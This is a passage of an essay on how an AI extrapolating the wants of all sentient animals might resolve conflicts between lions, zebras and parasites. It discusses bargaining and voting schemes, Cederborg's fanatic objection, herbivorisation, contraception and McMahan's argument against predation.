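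The ten zebras raise the same problem as the aliens on a smaller scale. Once the AI protects them from the lion, their only remaining objection to it is that it makes them nervous, but the nervousness of ten zebras still outweighs the lion's life. An animal can therefore lose its life under this rule without anyone feeling strongly about it.

Supporters of the wider base can reply that extrapolation might remove such dislikes, or that a superintelligence would find a way to satisfy both sides, such as keeping the aliens from ever noticing us. They can also say that a human-only version has the same problem if many people mildly dislike a small minority. These replies suggest that the bad outcome is less likely, but they don't show why it would be right for the AI to kill us if it found no other way.

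### Bargaining from a coin toss

A bargain protects the lion better because nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal. But the outcome then depends heavily on the baseline, which is what happens without a deal. If the baseline is nature, the hunting lion refuses F.

Suppose instead that if the three fail to agree, a coin toss decides between N and P. The toss gives the lion an average of 3.5 (from 7 and 0), the zebra 6 (from 3 and 9) and the larva 6.5. All three prefer F, which gives the hunting lion 5, the zebra 8 and the larva 7. They would not all accept any other of the four outcomes, because the zebra would refuse N, the lion would refuse P and the larva would refuse R.

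Several deals may be acceptable at once, so the AI needs a way to choose among them. The standard method, from the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply the parties' gains over the baseline and pick the deal with the largest product. For the hunting lion and the zebra, F gives (5 − 3.5) × (8 − 6) = 3. If we leave out R and let the AI also offer lotteries among the other three outcomes, no lottery has a larger product.

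Multiplying has the advantage that the AI doesn't need a common unit for the animals' scores. If we scored the lion out of 100 instead of 10, every product would be ten times larger and the same deal would win. Averages still have to be meaningful on each animal's own scale. Scoring the coin toss at 3.5 assumes that the lion would find it exactly as good as a guaranteed outcome with the same score.

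Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's method to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with the theories as the bargainers. Theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and the baseline is a matter of choice. They consider three kinds of baseline:

- an outcome fixed from outside, such as doing nothing;
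- a "random dictator" lottery, in which one party, picked by chance, gets its favourite outcome;
- a point that combines the worst available result for each party, even if no single outcome is that bad for everyone.

Lions and zebras differ from theories here because we know that if they don't agree, the lions go on hunting. Using that outcome as the baseline favours the lion, so a worst-for-everyone baseline may seem fairer. It would put the zebra at 3 and the lion at 0, and the hunting lion and the zebra would then settle on F.

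The random dictator gives a stranger result. If we leave out R again, the hunting lion's favourite is N and the zebra's is P, so the lottery is the coin toss above. But a lion that wants only food has F as its favourite, and the lottery between F and P gives the zebra an average of 8.5 and the lion 4. The zebra refuses F, because 8 is less than 8.5, and no other deal is better for both. The animals are left with the lottery, in which the lion has an even chance of starving. The easily satisfied lion does worse than the demanding one because its favourite outcome already gives the zebra most of what it wants.

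A lottery can also make group size matter again. If there are ten zebras and one hunting lion, each with an equal chance of being dictator, the zebras expect about 8.5 and again refuse F. They refuse it whenever there are more than five zebras per lion. Bargaining protects a minority only if the baseline does, and somebody has to choose the baseline.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is a worse way to handle moral uncertainty than at least one version of adding, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut.

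### A parliament and those who want others to suffer

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggested a looser form of bargaining for the same problem. Someone unsure about morality imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates make deals and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery in which an option with 10% of the votes had a 10% chance of winning. A majority therefore has a reason to bargain with even a small minority. In Bostrom's example, a person who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in a theory that aims at the greatest total happiness would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of their income to reducing threats to humanity's survival.

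In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of the hundred delegates representing her moral views, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about vertebrates, 10 care about all animals including clams, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. Kira would choose the pie if she followed only the theory she finds most likely to be true. But 60 delegates strongly object to the pie and none strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to negotiate a deal for the curry.

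Each theory has a fixed number of delegates, who decide which issues to use their influence on. In this sense the parliament reflects how much is at stake without comparing one theory's units with another's. The results can still form a cycle if the delegates vote on each pair of options separately, but a single vote on everything avoids this.

Arbital proposes using such a parliament within CEV, with delegates for people instead of theories. If we gave lions and zebras delegates too, we would hope for a deal like F. The zebra's delegate would treat the lion's vote for N as a real risk, and the lion's delegate would fear the vote for P.

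However, the same fear can make people accept terrible deals. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible for being heretics. Their delegates can vote for the maximum punishment. Since everybody has to act as if the vote were a lottery, the other delegates see a small chance of this unimaginably bad outcome. They can avoid it by agreeing to a lesser punishment, which the fanatics would also prefer to a small chance of the maximum. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can find a much worse one.

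Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023 and illustrated it with rough numbers. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for the rest, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the baseline is a random dictator, everyone else faces a 99% chance of heaven (+1) and a 1% chance of hell (−100), which averages 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so they would be slightly better off with nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject a random-dictator baseline, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, perhaps including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

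A lion is probably unlike the fanatics, who want the suffering itself and so can't be satisfied by any substitute. A lion that wants food is content with F, in which no zebra dies. Even a lion that wants to hunt probably wants the chase and the catch, and the zebra's pain is a side effect. As dictator in our example, that lion would choose N, which leaves the zebra at 3, the same poor score it has now. A wasp larva, too, would use a vote only to get food.

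But a party can be dangerous without wanting harm. The hunting lion prefers N only because it has just four options to choose from. With a superintelligence to serve it, a lion dictator might ask for vast plains stocked with slow zebras and endless hunting. The zebras would then have reason to give up a lot to keep the lion from winning the lottery. The trade is so uneven in Yudkowsky's example because the harm to the victims outweighs anything they could gain, and being eaten alive may well be worse for a zebra than a good life of grazing is good.

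The lion would still be easier to bargain with than a fanatic. Once it has enough meat, and perhaps something to chase, it has no reason to care what happens to zebras. An extrapolated predator that wanted its prey to suffer would be a fanatic in Cederborg's sense, but real predators show little sign of wanting that.

### Wants that need the victim's approval

Cederborg traces the problem to a lack of control. In a parliament of billions, one individual, Steve, has almost no influence over whether the AI adopts other people's wants about him. The proposed remedy is to count a want about Steve only if it is concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule protects everyone else. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both tests, so their delegates can no longer use it to threaten anyone.

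The lion's desire to eat a particular zebra fails too, because it isn't concern for the zebra and the zebra would not approve of it. The botfly's desire to stay in the zebra's stomach and the wasp larva's desire to eat its caterpillar fail for the same reason. Unlike adding, the rule excludes these desires no matter how many predators or parasites have them or how strong they are. It would also have excluded the aliens' dislike, since that was about us.

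It also protects the lion from the zebras. A zebra's want for lions to starve would not count, even if their deaths would calm it, because the want is about lions and they would not approve of it. The lion's want to chase zebras doesn't count either. The zebra's want to be safe is about itself and still counts. If the AI can supply meat, most of the remaining wants favor F.

If no such meat exists, the rule is much harder to apply. The lion wants to eat and go on living, which sounds like a want about itself. The zebra also wants to go on living. If the AI counts both wants, they conflict again, and it needs another rule to weigh them. It could instead treat any want that only a zebra's death can satisfy as a want about the zebra. The AI would then ignore the lion's hunger whenever zebras were the only food.

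The botfly raises the opposite difficulty. If the larva's want to stay in the stomach is about the zebra, then the zebra's want to be rid of the larva seems to be about the larva, and neither animal would approve of the other's want. A strict reading deletes both wants, so the AI has no want to act on and the larva stays. Most people would side with the zebra because it is the zebra's stomach, which adds the principle that each animal has a special claim over its own body. That principle does not come from either animal's wants.

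Approval can be misleading when a parasite has deceived or altered its host. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick willingly, and a caterpillar that wasps have altered may want to guard their cocoons. If the AI treats this behaviour as approval, the parasite's claim stands. If it asks what the warbler would approve of after learning that the chick was a cuckoo that had killed the warbler's young, the answer may change. More knowledge may not change the caterpillar's answer, because the wasps have changed what it wants.

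Cederborg offers the rule as one example from a large space of possible designs. Cederborg also gives a broader condition, described as necessary but not sufficient, that a modified design must no longer amount to doing what a group wants. The approval rule meets this condition, most clearly with predators and parasites, whose wants about their victims make up much of what the animals as a group want. By leaving those wants out, the designers would have decided, before consulting any animal, that nobody has a claim to another's body. That principle is attractive, but it largely settles the dispute between lion and zebra by itself.

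### Choosing without knowing your species

The remaining method is meant to get a fair answer out of self-interest. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi described an impartial choice as one you make as if you had an equal chance of being anyone it affects. The philosopher John Rawls later imagined people choosing the principles of their society from an "original position" behind a "veil of ignorance". The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics explains that these people don't know their place in society, so any of them could turn out to come from a rich or a poor family.

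Rawls did not extend this protection to animals, because he held that we owe justice to beings with a sense of justice. VanDeVeer (1979), in *Of Beasts, Persons, and the Original Position*, proposed modifying the original position to judge between the claims of humans and animals. The choosers may not favour the clever, because they might turn out to be dull, so it seems odd to let them favour beings who can reason morally when they might turn out to be pigs. Barry's *Why Not Noah's Ark?* suggests adding representatives of all sentient beings, but admits that negotiations in which no participant's species is known may seem a little bizarre.

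Rowlands (2009), in *Animal Rights*, also applies the original position to animals, arguing that the veil should hide species too, because nobody earns their species any more than they earn their talents or their family's money. Svolba (2016), in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?*, points out that this depends on a non-standard reading of the veil. Other critics object that the choosers would never agree to hide their species unless they already believed that animals mattered. They add that trees can also do well or badly, yet nobody wants to include trees in the original position. Moret's proposal avoids this last difficulty because it starts by including whatever may be sentient.

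Harsanyi's chooser would compare average scores, which amounts to adding. With one lion, ten zebras and ten larvae, the chooser would accept a 1 in 21 chance of being the lion and starving in return for a slightly better life as a zebra, so P wins as before. The result also depends on which animals the chooser could turn out to be. If it could only be one still alive afterwards, starving the lion would remove the lowest score from the average. With one animal of each kind and a lion that wants food, the average would then be 8 for P and about 7.7 for F. The chooser therefore has to count the animals alive at the time of the choice, who are also the ones Moret's AI consults.

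Rawls thought that people behind the veil would give special weight to the worst place in society, because they don't know the odds and can't afford to lose. A chooser who looked only at the worst place would compare these scores:

| | N | P | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score, lion wants food | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Worst score, lion wants the hunt | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

F wins for either kind of lion, and adding more zebras doesn't change that. This is the main advantage over Harsanyi's version. But if the AI has no meat to offer, the chooser prefers nature as it is, because a zebra's 3 is better than a starving lion's 0.

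That last result depends on giving every zebra the same score. The 3 is a rough average of a zebra's prospects, but some zebras live for years while lions catch others as foals. If we score each animal separately, the foal's life may be as bad as the starving lion's, or worse. N then has no clear advantage, and the chooser has to compare those two lives. Some philosophers argue that choosers who didn't know their species would in any case prefer something closer to adding than to Rawls's principles.

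The method also gives perfect agreement, which no other rule here does, but only because everyone behind the veil is in the same position and so reasons alike. One chooser would be enough. If an AI extrapolated the lion and the zebra into two such choosers, they would agree completely. But the lion would no longer know it was a lion and would care equally about every animal it might become, so it would have lost most of what made its volition a lion's.

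The chooser still needs detailed knowledge of lions. To score F, it has to know how a lion feels about eating every day and never hunting, and a model of a real lion could supply that. The lion's wants would then be evidence about how good each place is. Whoever designed the chooser would decide whether to weigh those wants equally with the zebra's or to look first at the worst place, since no lion wants to be impartial between lions and zebras.

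## Removing the conflict by changing the animals or their food

In the earlier examples, the AI could do much more for both animals when it could offer F, the outcome in which zebras are safe and lions eat meat grown without animals. Those examples assumed a supply of this meat, but in practice somebody would have to make it and get lions to eat it. Other proposals would change lions' descendants so that they no longer want meat, or stop lions from breeding so that they die out. All of these would end the conflict, but only some would give the lion what it wants.

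### Substitute food

Cultured meat is animal tissue grown from cells in tanks. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use technology to end all suffering, proposes feeding it to lions in his 2009 essay *Reprogramming Predators*, published on the website of his organisation, BLTC. He expects lions to be easier to supply than humans because lions are less fussy about texture.

Nutrition is probably a smaller obstacle than quantity. Manufacturers already add synthetic taurine to cat food, and in 2025 a British shop began selling dog treats made partly from cultured chicken. Producing enough meat may still be possible. Pearce puts the number of lions in Africa at about 30,000. If each ate 7 kilograms a day, they would need about 77,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 0.02% of the meat humans now produce. The cultured-meat industry is still very far from making that much.

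Substitute food satisfies the lion's hunger without changing the lion. It leaves something unsatisfied only if the lion also wants to hunt. Other predators would be harder to feed. In *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals?*, the AI engineer RogerDearnaley (2023) points out that many snakes refuse food that doesn't wriggle. Most carnivores are very different from lions. They include water fleas and tiny beetle larvae, and many attack anything that looks like prey unless they are completely full, so an AI that fed them would still have to guard their prey.

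### Separate habitats and robot prey

Lions and zebras could live apart, with people or machines bringing the lions their food. Zoos already do this on a small scale with meat from slaughtered animals, and fences can hold lions over large areas, as they do in reserves such as Lewa. Bruers and colleagues consider separation the best alternative to their own proposal, but object that the fences and food would be expensive for as long as the arrangement lasted.

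A fence that stops lions from reaching zebras may also stop both animals from going where they want to go. Young male lions leave the pride they grew up in and may travel a long way to find another, and many zebras migrate with the rains.

Robot prey would leave more of the lion's life intact. Bruers and colleagues suggest robots that look and move like prey, feel nothing, and release cultured meat when a predator catches them. In the earlier example, the lion that wants the hunt scored F at 5 and nature as it is at 7. If robots raised that lion's score for F to 8, the lion, the zebra and the botfly would all prefer F to nature as it is, and the AI would no longer need to know which kind of lion it was dealing with.

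Engineers can build four-legged robots that run over rough ground, but they have not built one that a lion would mistake for a zebra, let alone one that could survive being caught every few days. Someone would also have to repair and refill the robots, so predation would resume if civilisation collapsed. For this reason Bruers and colleagues want to use them only as a stopgap.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on bargaining between people with different values, suggests robot animals for people who enjoy watching wildlife, with the robots' conscious suffering switched off at moments such as being eaten. But a robot that needed such a switch might be sentient, and Moret's AI would then have to consult it too.

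### Letting predators die out

Predators could also die out without anybody killing them. Pearce describes giving long-acting contraceptives to all carnivores, while using them more selectively on zebras, buffalo and wildebeest to prevent overcrowding. Vets in some African reserves already use hormone implants that keep lionesses infertile for a year or more.

A lion alive today could go on hunting and eating as before. It would lose only its cubs, though for a lioness that may be a great loss. After the last lion died, no lion would have wants to satisfy or frustrate. Pearce tentatively predicts that centuries from now lions will survive only in digital archives, but he adds that "prediction is not advocacy".

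This plan might get little support from the animals Moret's AI consults, because the AI counts only animals that already exist. Today's zebras would spend most of their lives alongside today's lions, so the main benefit would go to zebras not yet born. Living humans who care about future zebras could support the plan, but other humans would want to keep lions.

Bruers and colleagues reject extinction mainly because losing so many species would make ecosystems less resilient, and because they doubt that society would accept it. Extinction would also be hard to undo, since people might not know how to bring predators back if ecosystems without them turned out worse for animals.

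### Breeding lions that eat plants

Bruers and colleagues propose herbivorisation, which means changing a predator species over many generations until it lives on plants. They would leave living predators unchanged and alter eggs, sperm or embryos, so that each generation had a body and preferences slightly better suited to eating plants. The changes would affect teeth, jaw joints, chewing muscles and gut, and perhaps add sympathy for other species. They might also alter plants to give the former predators more protein and to regrow faster.

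Evolution has made a similar change several times. Giant pandas, red pandas and kinkajous all belong to the order Carnivora and live mostly on plants, although their ancestors ate meat. These examples show that the change is possible, but not that it is easy or pleasant. A giant panda still has a short, carnivore-like gut, digests less than a fifth of the bamboo it eats, and spends about half of every day eating. Bruers and colleagues see no reason why a herbivore's life should be worse than a predator's, but a badly designed herbivore could have a worse life.

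The proposed tools include gene editing, selective breeding and gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced wolf pups with 20 edits in 14 genes, chosen to make them resemble extinct dire wolves. Making a wolf that thrives on grass would be a far larger task, and biologists don't know which genes it would involve. Researchers have used selective breeding to change predatory behavior in voles, but they made the voles more predatory.

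Bruers and colleagues propose several safeguards. Scientists would first study the likely effects and release altered animals only when confident about those effects. The change would be gradual, and robot prey would reduce the killing in the meantime. Afterwards, people would watch for animals that evolved back into predators. If the project went wrong, the same techniques might turn the herbivores back into carnivores.

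Proceeding cautiously would prolong the harm to prey. If the change took fifty generations, lions might go on killing zebras for two centuries or more. The laboratory work would also harm some predators. Bruers and colleagues reply that these animals would be few compared with the prey that predators would otherwise kill.

They use a "reversal test" to answer the objection that nobody understands ecosystems well enough to do this safely. If turning some predators into herbivores would make animals' lives worse, we can ask whether turning some herbivores into predators would make their lives better. If both changes would be bad, the present amount of predation must be about the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence because evolution does not select for animal welfare.

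This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nature already has the ideal number of predators. It is weaker against someone who thinks any large change is risky, since a change in either direction could disrupt relationships that species depend on. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who devised the test in 2006, accepted that risks and transition costs can be good reasons to leave things alone.

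### What happens when predators disappear

The ecological risk is that prey multiply until they run out of food. Bruers and colleagues think this is avoidable. Adult elephants, rhinos and hippos have few predators and generally don't strip their surroundings bare. Animals eat less than 20% of plant matter on land, which may leave food for new herbivores. Some rodents also breed less when they are crowded.

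The elephants are a doubtful example. Pearce, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had earlier cited contraception for elephants in South Africa's Kruger National Park as a kinder alternative to culling. Managers there evidently thought the elephants could become too numerous. A low birth rate slows a herd's growth, but the herd keeps growing until deaths catch up with births. The uneaten plant matter may not help much either, because a lot of it is wood or tough leaves.

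In 2001, John Terborgh and colleagues described a forest in Venezuela where flooding from a dam had turned hilltops into islands. Islands of less than a hectare were too small to support animals that eat mammals and reptiles. On these islands, rodents, howler monkeys, iguanas and leafcutter ants lived at 10 to 100 times their density on the nearby mainland. Seedlings and saplings of the tall forest trees had become scarce, so the forest was not replacing itself. The water also kept some of the animals from leaving, which probably made the crowding worse than it would be in an open landscape.

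The animals can suffer badly too. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, which had no wolves. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they needed in winter. Nearly all of them died the next winter, which was unusually harsh, and the biologist David Klein found only 42 alive in 1966. If the survivors had been able to choose, they might have chosen wolves over starvation.

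Turning the herbivores back into predators might not undo the damage to their ecosystem. RogerDearnaley describes plants recovering after wolves returned to places that had lost them, but in Yellowstone the recovery is disputed. N. Thompson Hobbs and colleagues reported in 2024, after a twenty-year experiment, that streamside willows had mostly failed to recover. Beavers had left while wolves were absent, and without beaver dams the ground had become too dry for willows.

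The same objection is stronger at sea. RogerDearnaley notes that almost every sea animal large enough to see eats other animals, which eat smaller ones, down to creatures that eat microscopic algae. Without carnivores, nearly all the remaining animals would be too small to see. Herbivorisation would keep the larger fish, but they would need some way to live on those algae or on seaweed.

### Contraception in place of predators

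Births equal deaths in a herd of steady size. Predators caused 55% of the deaths recorded in studies of tagged animals. If predation ended in a herd where it had caused that share, births would have to fall by 55% to keep the herd steady, assuming that deaths from other causes stayed the same. Births per female would have to fall further if females lived longer and so had more breeding years.

The wild horses of Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland, have no predators, and in 1994 managers began darting the mares with a contraceptive vaccine. Jay Kirkpatrick and Allison Turner reported in 2008 that the herd stopped growing within two years but took about eight to start declining. After eleven years it had shrunk from 175 horses to 135.

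One reason for the delay was that the vaccinated mares lived longer. Those treated for three years or more died at about 20 on average, compared with about six for untreated mares. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, since a mare had to survive for several years to receive that much treatment. But pregnancy and nursing are hard on a horse, so the vaccine probably improved many mares' lives, unless they wanted foals.

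Fertility control can replace predators for a small herd whose keepers can recognise each animal. Controlling fertility is much harder in species that produce many young. RogerDearnaley gives the example of salmon, which lay thousands of eggs, most of which normally die. If nearly all the young survived, a single pair could produce more fish than a river's whole spawning run. Managers could let only one pair breed, but the next generation would all be siblings. To avoid inbreeding, they would need a contraceptive that left every pair with only slightly more than two viable eggs.

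### A planetary-scale zoo

RogerDearnaley raised many of these difficulties in an online exchange about Moret's paper. An AI that protected every sentient animal from hunger, disease, predators and parasites would have to provide food, health care and birth control for all of them, including insects. RogerDearnaley called the result a "planetary-scale zoo" and asked whether Moret had considered the practicalities.

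If the keepers of such a zoo disappeared, predators altered so that they could not hunt might die out. RogerDearnaley therefore suggests giving predators an engineered gene and adding a drug to their substitute food, which together would suppress hunting. If the food stopped coming, the drug would wear off and the animals could hunt again before they starved.

Bruers and colleagues, by contrast, count the permanence of herbivorisation as an advantage, because nobody would need to feed a lion that digests grass. But people or machines would still have to keep herbivore numbers down. If they stopped, the former lions and the zebras might multiply until they starved, with no predators left to eat the surplus.

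### Parasites without a substitute

RogerDearnaley considers parasites a harder case than predators because an internal parasite may need a living body, while a lion needs meat, which need not come from an animal that can suffer. To keep the parasite without harming anyone, the AI might have to grow tissue from the right host species that has no working nerve cells, and keep that tissue alive on a machine like those in intensive care.

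RogerDearnaley supports the campaign to eradicate guinea worms even if they are sentient, because their life cycle depends on injuring people. People swallow the larvae when they drink water containing infected water fleas. A female can grow to more than two feet long inside a person, and about a year after infection it comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg. Many people put the leg in water to relieve the burning, and the worm then releases new larvae into the water.

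A host supplies a parasite with several things. A tapeworm has no mouth or gut, so it has to live surrounded by food that another animal has digested. The host also keeps it warm and wet, and carries its eggs to places where they can infect something else. Many parasites need two or three host species in turn, so the AI would have to replace each host.

Some parasites may be easier to satisfy than a lion. Biologists have raised the larvae of certain parasitoid wasps on artificial food instead of live caterpillars. In China they have reared *Trichogramma* wasps, which normally grow inside the eggs of other insects, in artificial eggs made from plastic film. Many of the recipes contain insect blood, so insects still die to make them. But a wasp larva that wants only to eat and grow would presumably be content in a plastic egg, while a lion confined as tightly might miss a great deal.

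Turning parasites into free-living animals would be a kind of herbivorisation, though Bruers and colleagues apply their proposal only to animals that hunt. The change is easiest to imagine for botflies, because the larvae of many related flies live in dung or rotting plants. A tapeworm would need a mouth, a gut and a way of finding food, and it is hard to see how the resulting animal would still be a tapeworm.

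Moret replies to these objections that the AI would act on what animals would want after extrapolation, not on their present wants. It might find that they would want to become far more intelligent. If not, Moret expects them to favour something like Pearce's programme of redesigning nature, and sees nothing wrong in principle with intervening. Moret also admits that the exchange made Sentientist CEV seem less likely to be the best choice overall.

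This reply is more convincing about predators than about parasites. More intelligence might change what a guinea worm wants, but its body would still need a host. If no substitute for the host is possible, the AI would have to harm the host, frustrate the worm or change the worm so much that it no longer needed a host.

### Satisfying a want and removing it

Suppose somebody gives Fred a pill that makes him stop wanting the diamond. He will no longer be disappointed, but he still won't have what he wanted. Unless he wished to lose the desire, giving him the pill is very different from giving him box B.

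Some of Pearce's suggestions resemble the pill. Researchers have steered rats by stimulating reward centres in their brains with electrodes, and Pearce imagines doing the same with predators fitted with cameras and tracking devices. The animals would feel pleasure whenever they behaved peacefully and would never feel forced. Pearce also suggests removing prey animals' fear once predators are harmless, and cites *Toxoplasma*'s effect on rodents as evidence that this is possible.

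An animal that doesn't feel coerced may still have lost something it wanted. The caterpillar that guards wasps' cocoons, for example, may not feel coerced. Bruers and colleagues recognise this problem with altering prey so that it no longer minds being attacked. They note that we would find it perverse to alter people so that they didn't mind being slaves.

Herbivorisation avoids giving any animal the pill, since none loses a desire it already has. The living lion still wants to hunt, and its distant descendants never do. But their contentment doesn't satisfy the living lion's desire. The AI would be replacing hard-to-please minds with more easily satisfied ones.

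Moret's rule against counting future beings is meant to stop the AI from treating the future happiness of grazing lions as a reason to create them. The reason would have to come from what existing animals and people want, including the lions whose descendants the AI proposed to change.

### Three species that change to suit one another

So far only the predator or its prey has had to change. *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's 2009 story illustrating some ideas about ethics, describes a compromise in which everyone changes. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters believe it is right to eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer terribly. The Superhappies feel what others feel and want to end pain, including ordinary human pain.

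In *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, the Superhappies propose changing all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their children before the children became conscious, so the children could still flee, scream and make simple objections but would not suffer. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Superhappies would learn to enjoy art, humour and more complicated pleasures. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them before they became conscious.

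Under a similar deal for lions and zebras, zebras might bear extra foals that ran from lions but never became conscious. The lions would still hunt and eat meat. But each mare would have to carry foals for lions to eat, and would probably try to protect them. The AI could remove her attachment to those foals, but then it would be changing the zebra to satisfy the lion. With millions of species in the base, every compromise might require further changes, until few animals resembled the ones whose wants the AI set out to satisfy.

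The deal is also not voluntary, since the Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse and plan to force them. Before hearing the offer, the human crew considers altering Babyeater children and sterilising or imprisoning the adults. They then realise that the Superhappies could treat humans the same way. Yudkowsky wrote two endings, one in which humanity accepts the changes and one in which the crew destroys an inhabited star system to escape them.

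Some readers proposed leaving adult Babyeaters alone and altering only their young, before they became conscious, which is close to herbivorisation. This would change no existing mind, but it would not give the adults what they wanted. They believed that eating their children was right, and presumably wanted their descendants to believe it too. Herbivorisation would go against a lion's wants in the same way only if lions also want their descendants to be like them.

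### Whether a lion would accept grazing cubs

A lioness probably has no opinion about how her distant descendants should live. She wants the cubs in front of her to be safe and fed, and she brings them meat because it keeps them alive. If the AI added only a few facts to her model, she might accept cubs that thrived on grass as readily as ones that thrived on zebra. She might object if the grass-eating cubs were weak, or if she couldn't recognise them as her own.

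Pearce describes Kamunyak, a lioness in Kenya who adopted baby oryxes, a kind of antelope, at least six times between 2002 and 2004. She protected them from other predators and sometimes let a mother oryx come to feed her calf. A UNESCO official thought she must have a mental aberration. Even if her behaviour was abnormal, it shows that a lion can become attached to a young plant-eater.

Not objecting is still different from consenting. A lioness that cared only about healthy cubs would have no reason to prefer grazing cubs to hunting ones. She might accept the change in return for better food or safer cubs, as the lion that wants food accepts F. If the change took many generations and her own cubs had to eat a poor diet in the meantime, she would have good reason to refuse.

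Pearce imagines a lion with enough intelligence and moral understanding to grasp what hunting does to zebras. He suggests that it would want to change, as a decent person would on learning that they had caused terrible pain for no good reason. But a lion that would otherwise starve has a very good reason to hunt. Much of the lion's agreement would also come from what somebody had added to it, as with any heavily extrapolated lion.

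The AI could instead ask each generation about the next. A lion might accept cubs that ate slightly more plants, those cubs might accept the same for their own young, and so on until the last generation ate only grass. The first lion would not have agreed to that result. Today's lions and the grass-eating ones would probably each prefer their own diet.

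## Whether anyone should take the prey's side

Someone might want to make lions' descendants eat grass for the zebras' sake, even if the lions would refuse. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that would be right, but they mostly ask which harms humans should prevent, and rarely what the lion and the zebra could agree on. If an AI found no agreement between the two, its designers might look to these philosophers for a reason to favour one of them.

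### McMahan's argument

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan makes the best-known case for the prey. It first appeared in *The Meat Eaters*, a 2010 newspaper essay that the National Humanities Center also put online, and then at greater length in *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2015). The argument has four steps:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, whatever causes it.
2. Anyone who can prevent suffering therefore has some reason to do so.
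3. Predators cause a vast amount of suffering, and they deprive their victims of the good experiences they would have had.
4. We therefore have a reason to reduce predation, or end it, if we can do so without causing greater harm.

McMahan claims only that we have a reason to prevent the suffering of prey, and that other reasons may outweigh it. He thinks our reason not to cause suffering is stronger than our reason to prevent it, so closing factory farms comes before protecting zebras. But he sees no way to hold that an animal's pain matters when a human causes it but not when a lion does.

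Some people doubt the third step because injured animals may release natural painkillers. McMahan grants that some prey may go numb, but notes that people who have survived animal attacks report agonising pain. Kruuk, who studied the Serengeti's hyenas, watched four of them attack a wildebeest that died about ten minutes after it stopped running. The predator also gets a meal, but McMahan replies that the prey loses all the meals it would have eaten later, and he knows of no reason to think carnivores enjoy their food more.

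The condition in the fourth step matters a great deal, because McMahan accepts that the risk of prey multiplying and starving is a strong objection to almost any attempt to reduce predation now. But he expects ecologists to learn more, and thinks we should decide in advance what to do with that knowledge.

He also thinks some choices are already safe enough to make. Only a few hundred Siberian tigers remain, so their disappearance would presumably change the region's ecology very little. Gradually bringing back a large population might also do little ecological damage. If both options are safe, the suffering of the tigers' future prey is a reason to let the tigers die out, unless some other predator would eat the same animals.

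Someone who has to combine animals' opposed wants could use McMahan's approach without needing the animals to agree. The lion's hunger and the zebra's terror are both harms, and the AI would compare them. It would feed the lions meat grown without animals if it could, even if they missed hunting, as long as they suffered less from boredom than the zebras had from being eaten. Without such meat, McMahan would rather sterilise predators than starve them, which spares living lions the worst of the harm.

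This is close to adding up the animals' scores, and it depends on the same comparisons between species. But McMahan counts suffering and lost well-being rather than wants as such. If billions of aliens mildly disliked us, their dislike would not count unless our existence made their lives worse.

### Playing God and the value of species

Many people feel that redesigning nature would be "playing God". McMahan replies that there is no god whose role we could usurp. He also gives a reply that may appeal more to believers. People make this accusation against those who change nature on purpose, but human industry already drives many species to extinction as a side effect, and a god who objected to deliberate changes would presumably object to these extinctions too. In the later work, he adds that believers generally approve of stopping a violent crime, even though God could punish the criminal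 afterwards.

A secular version has guided much American wildlife policy since the 1960s. It holds that people should stay out of wilderness because their past interventions were mostly selfish or ignorant. McMahan considers this a good reason for caution, but one that will weaken as the science improves.

The value of species is a harder problem for McMahan. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that people treat existing species as sacred. They think it is terrible for a species of bird to die out but see no point in engineering new ones. McMahan suspects that this view has implications that are hard to accept. If no new species can make up for a lost one, the world would have been better if the earliest species had never died out, even if humans had then never evolved. He also asks why donkeys as a group should have a special value that mules lack, merely because donkeys can breed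 with one another.

McMahan argues that even if species have value in themselves, that value can't be unlimited. He imagines a rare, ugly predator that eats only the people of one remote region and has no other effect on the world. Hardly anyone would let it keep eating them to preserve the species. He concludes that if human suffering can outweigh a species' value, enough animal suffering can too. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how to measure the value of a species, but the same uncertainty affects anyone who wants to preserve lions even though zebras suffer as a result.

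An AI working only from animals' wants would not have to consider the value of species. A lion wants to live and may want cubs, but presumably no lion cares how many species of big cat there are. The value of species could enter the AI's reasoning only through humans, either as something they want or as a rule the designers supply.

### From a reason to a duty

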